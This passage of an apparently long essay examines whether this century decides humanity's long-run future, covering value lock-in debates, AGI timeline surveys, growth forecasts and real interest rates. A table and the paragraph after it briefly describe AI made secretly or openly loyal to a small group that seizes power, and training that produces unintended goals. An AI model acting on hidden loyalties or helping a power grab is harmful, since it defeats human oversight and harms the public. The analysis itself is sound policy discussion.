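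Hanson made a broader criticism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He thinks the book confuses two processes: a single power with fixed values taking over the world, and competition gradually favouring whichever values spread best, without anyone taking over. Immortality isn't enough for the first process, since firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change. Software doesn't die either, but people keep altering it and it stops working well. Hanson thinks only a very sudden takeover by one AI could produce the kind of lock-in MacAskill fears, and he doubts this will happen. Even a power that controlled Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

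The AGI-enforced constitution partly answers this objection because it includes a way to detect and undo changes in values, which firms and cities lack. No one knows whether it would work. The point about aliens weakens claims that changes could last forever, but a billion years is more than long enough for effects that last millions of years.

Hanson also sees risks in both weak and strong world governments. In the Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, he suggests that global governance might make the whole world system more likely to decay, as many kinds of system do. That possibility is a reason to doubt that lock-in would last. In another post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he had missed the most worrying case, a world government that is competent but has bad values. This is close to what MacAskill fears.

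Competition could also lead to a lasting result that nobody wanted. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" and gives farming as a precedent. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Similarly, competition among digital minds might favour those that work hardest or make the most copies of themselves, whatever else they care about.

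Assadi says a world government, strong cooperation between states, or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent this. If such a future is inevitable without them, its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong cooperation given that, and a 50% chance of no defensive advantage given both. The chance that all three are missing is then 18%. These numbers are only an illustration, but dismissing the possibility would require being very confident that at least one of the three will exist.

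### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky divides the possibilities into three groups:

- **Chosen lock-in:** governments fix whatever features of their societies they like.
- **Predictable competition:** rivalry fills the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, which may do little except pursue resources.
- **Continuing openness:** societies stay free and unpredictable, perhaps because people took deliberate steps to prevent the other two outcomes.

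Suppose all three outcomes are equally likely today and this century determines which one we get. Karnofsky thinks the century would then be extraordinarily important even if the result is openness, because either of the others could have happened instead. Much of Hanson's criticism therefore doesn't undermine his argument, since it is mainly a reason to think competition is more likely than chosen lock-in.

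But the argument holds only if this century decides the long-run outcome. If competition would prevail whatever people did, the result would last without anyone having influenced it. Karnofsky notes that an open society has endless chances to choose lock-in, while even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could make it permanent. If the chance of choosing it were 1% per century, an open society would have a 37% chance of staying open for 100 centuries and less than a one in 20,000 chance of staying open for 1,000. The decisive century would then probably be a later one.

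Openness could last for millions of years only if something protected it for that long. MacAskill calls a version of this the "lock-in paradox," in which people may need to make some institutions permanent so that no one can lock in everything else.

### Can liberal institutions correct mistakes?

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think writers on the long-term future underestimate markets and democracy. They compare these writers to Karl Marx, who noticed real problems in early industrial economies and predicted a crisis. Instead, wages rose and democracies built welfare states. Nobody could have planned the details, such as coal mining jobs being replaced by jobs like operating ultrasound machines.

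They apply this to the worry that the first settlers in space will own it forever. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates those markets today. Owners trade resources to people who can use them better. If they refuse to sell, others have a reason to invent substitutes, and a government can break up a firm that becomes too powerful.

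The examples are good evidence that early wealth doesn't settle everything, but the conditions behind them might not last. Rockefeller died, and new inventions kept changing what was valuable. An immortal owner at technological maturity would face neither problem. Trade might change who owned the stars, but MacAskill points out that the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one, since people who start with nothing have little to trade. He also warns that even democracies could become autocratic once governments no longer need people as workers or soldiers.

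Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions will need updating, perhaps radically, and that elections could break down if AI voters can easily copy themselves. The future they prefer would also last a very long time. If it depends on rules that people write during the transition to advanced AI, that is another reason to think the transition matters.

### What is left without lock-in?

Even if nothing people do this century lasts a million years, Karnofsky thinks the hypothesis would still hold in its more modest sense, because this century would be humans' last chance to shape the handover.

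How much is lost depends on how quickly the effects fade. If the influence of this century's decisions halved every 1,000 years, its total effect would equal about 1,440 years at full strength. That is tiny compared with a billion years, so people who care mainly about the very distant future would lose most of their reason to treat this century as special, though the effect would still be very large for people who care mainly about the next fifty generations.

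### Which decisions can't wait?

MacAskill's earlier work on the hinge of history gave a good general reason for delay, which is that later people will probably know more. It doesn't apply when delay itself produces a lasting result. The proposals in *Better Futures* suggest several decisions of this kind:

| Decision | What might happen if nobody makes it in time |
| --- | --- |
| Whom military and police AI should obey | a small group makes the AI loyal to itself and uses it to keep power |
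| What goals advanced AI should have | training produces goals by accident, and the AI helps to design its successors |
| Who may claim resources in space | the first to arrive keep them |
| Which rights AI systems should have | early habits become hard to reverse once AI systems outnumber people |
| How long new global institutions should last | emergency powers become permanent |

The first decision may be the most urgent, because a seizure of power could let a few people make the others. MacAskill cites an analysis of three dangers: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the best AI for planning, hacking or developing weapons. Possible safeguards include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, buying military AI from several companies, and having more than one branch of government oversee it.

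Other questions can wait, such as what an ideal society would be like or how to divide distant galaxies, but somebody has to keep them open. A treaty might ban claims on other star systems for 50 years so that better-informed people could write the permanent rules. MacAskill suggests making new global agreements explicitly temporary for this reason.

In his Overcoming Bias review, Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects would also be strong enough to impose its own values. An expiry date helps only if people outside the institution can still enforce it when it arrives. If the institution controlled all the military AI, its leaders could extend their term, which is the first step towards escape velocity. A temporary agreement is therefore safer if several countries keep the means to defend themselves, even though this leaves more of the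 competition that the agreement was meant to restrain.

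## What do researchers, forecasters and markets expect?

People often treat three questions about AI as one: when transformative AI will arrive, how fast technology and output will change afterwards, and how long the effects will last. Researchers have surveyed experts on the first question many times, on the second a few times, and on the third hardly ever. The closest to a survey on the third is a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, described by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That estimate leaves out other lasting outcomes, such as a constitution that AI enforces forever.

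### When will it arrive?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its April and May 2026 survey about AGI. To count as AGI, an AI system had to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

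The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century. Including it gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is a little before 2060, close to Karnofsky's 2021 estimate for transformative AI. But the panel was forecasting AI that can do desk work, which might arrive well before AI that can also run a laboratory or a factory.

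The same panellists rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that compares technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. These add up to a 35% chance of something like transformative AI, which is defined by its effects, but the experts' median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians, since a few very high answers can raise an average. Some experts may also think that AI could have an enormous impact without meeting the strict definition of AGI.

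Forecast dates have moved much closer. Two earlier surveys of AI researchers gave median dates of 2061 and 2059 for AI outperforming humans at all tasks. A 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers gave a median of 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, as O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026. Metaculus users may have different views from the institute's panel, but they were also answering a different question.

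Some heads of AI companies expect much faster progress and warn that superintelligence is imminent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of forecasts from the institute's panel were far more cautious. These leaders know the technology well, but they also have a financial interest in its success, and people who doubt that AI will achieve much are less likely to run an AI company.

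### How much would growth rise?

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separated the question of whether powerful AI will arrive soon from the question of how fast the economy would grow if it did. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked people to forecast American economic growth, first without conditions and then assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them at least as cheaply and reliably. Autonomous researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents knew that the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

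These were the median forecasts of annual growth for 2045 to 2049:

| Group | Overall forecast | Assuming rapid progress | Typical 10th to 90th percentile, assuming rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

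No group's median forecast comes close to 30% annual growth. The median economist expects the economy to double every 20 years instead of every 28, even 15 to 20 years after AI surpasses people at most tasks. By contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the wide range of growth estimates largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists don't. But Karger and colleagues found that economists who were told to assume extremely capable AI still forecast modest growth, which suggests that this difference in expectations is only part of the explanation. Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16% of the total variance in economists' forecasts for 2030, compared with only 0.3% for disagreement about how capable AI would become. Most of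 the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

Economists most often explained their forecasts by slow diffusion, comparing AI with electrification, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. Their forecasts therefore depend partly on the historical evidence about diffusion. If AI that can do whole jobs would spread much faster than electric motors did, most of these economists are wrong for the same reason.

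Some respondents also seem not to have fully accepted the scenario. Those who departed from it usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which matters because an industrial explosion needs capable robots. The survey website also displayed past growth figures prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to them. Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's former employer, paid for the study, but the result counts against his view, so the funding is no reason to suspect it.

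Earlier surveys of economists are harder to interpret. In 2023 the Centre for Macroeconomics asked European economists how AI would affect global growth over the next decade. Chow and colleagues report that 64% chose "increase (to 4-6%)" and 36% chose "remain unchanged". But many in the first group commented that they expected a smaller increase, which was not an option.

### Why interest rates might reveal what investors expect

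Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be more informative than their survey answers. Chow and colleagues propose looking at long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be either very rich or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now. If many people expected either outcome, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

In a simple version of the standard model, the real interest rate is roughly

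*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With impatience at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, 2% growth implies a real interest rate of about 3%, while 30% growth implies about 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate would be about 8%.

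Share prices are less useful for this purpose. Rapid growth might raise them, but a risk of extinction would lower them, so the two effects could cancel out.

Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates have tended to precede faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and that rates rise when forecasters expect more growth. These findings support the theory for ordinary changes in growth, but no country has had decades of 30% growth to test it on.

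The test is also much better at detecting confidence than a modest probability. If a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, that payment is worthless to investors who will be dead by then and worth very little to those who will be enormously rich. If investors think there is a 10% chance of one of these outcomes, the bond loses at most about 10% of its value today. That raises its yearly return over the 30 years by only about a third of a percentage point.

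| Chance of great wealth or extinction before the bond pays | Largest rise in the 10-year rate | Largest rise in the 30-year rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

### What rates show in 2026

Real rates are high by recent standards. The American 30-year rate was 2.75% at the end of March, when Basil Halperin, one of the test's authors, discussed it in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). By mid-July it had reached 3.05%, the highest since the government resumed selling 30-year inflation-linked bonds in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice's *Three Percent Real TIPS Yields* (2026). The 30-year record is 4.40%, set between 1998 and 2001. The 10-year rate was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs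 to 2.91%* (2026).

Halperin concluded in March that markets were not predicting 30% growth with strong confidence. That still seems right, at least for the next decade. A 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years could add about seven percentage points to the 10-year interest rate, more than twice its actual level. The 30-year rate is much weaker evidence, because a 25% chance of either outcome would add at most one point, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of other factors.

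Real interest rates jumped after the United States announced new tariffs and again after the war with Iran began, as Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) points out. A Reuters columnist argues that bond markets may finally be responding to plans for AI spending. But heavy borrowing by companies to build data centres can push rates up even if nobody expects explosive growth.

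If expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates, rates should rise when AI turns out to be better than investors thought. So far they have fallen instead. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) covers 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus users expected general AI sooner.

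Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found the same pattern with a different method. They estimated the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances passed. It rose by about 1.2 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, but fell by a total of about 0.3 points over the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government borrowing explained roughly a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

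There are several possible reasons for the falls:

- **Who gets the money:** the gains from AI might go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds become poorer. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
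- **Uncertainty:** people may save more when they don't know how AI will affect them. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from technology companies' spending that long-term growth will average about 7% a year. In their model, the risk around that forecast is so large that the safe rate rises by only half a point.
- **Better goods:** Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), argues that people might save more if a dollar will buy much better things in the future.
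- **Safer government debt:** faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors might accept a lower return on government bonds.

Andrews and Farboodi find that a change in uncertainty probably explains little of the fall, but they can't choose between the other explanations. Maresca's models show how much the answer depends on assumptions. In an earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push interest rates up sharply.

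These objections weaken the test most for growth of 5 or 10%, which might hardly affect interest rates or might even lower them. The test is stronger against a near-certain growth explosion within ten years. It gives almost no information about the second half of the century, because the longest bonds it uses mature in about 30 years.

### Can forecasters be trusted?

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the relevant experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July 2025.

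Later forecasts fell behind just as quickly. In the 2025 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues describe, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year later. In spring 2026, panellists forecast the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed.

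These are some of the most striking cases, not a full record, and events given a 2.3% chance should occasionally happen. But these forecasts all underestimated progress, and the panel gave its AGI dates before the mathematical breakthroughs of autumn 2026, so there is good reason to think 2050 is too late. This evidence doesn't justify raising the growth forecasts conditional on rapid progress, because they already take the capabilities as given, and nobody has a track record of forecasting growth after AGI.

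People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Correcting for experience and location made little difference to the main results, but the correction can't account for how interested people were in AI.

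Wording can also change the results. Karger and colleagues gave respondents three scenarios for AI in 2030, and even in the "slow" one, AI handles half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* objects that respondents to the panel's similar question could not choose "none of these". Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario still had to pick it. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later revised its report after criticism of how it had framed the question.

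Karnofsky pointed out in 2021 that no field of experts studies the whole question, which would limit even a perfect survey. AI researchers know most about what AI may soon be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how factories expand or why economies grow. Economists study growth, but mostly in economies where people do the work. Hardly anyone is an expert on whether a political system could last for a million years. Karnofsky therefore says that no expert consensus supports or contradicts his claims. It is unreasonable, then, to dismiss the hypothesis because most economists expect modest growth, or to treat AI researchers' predicted dates as support for all four links.
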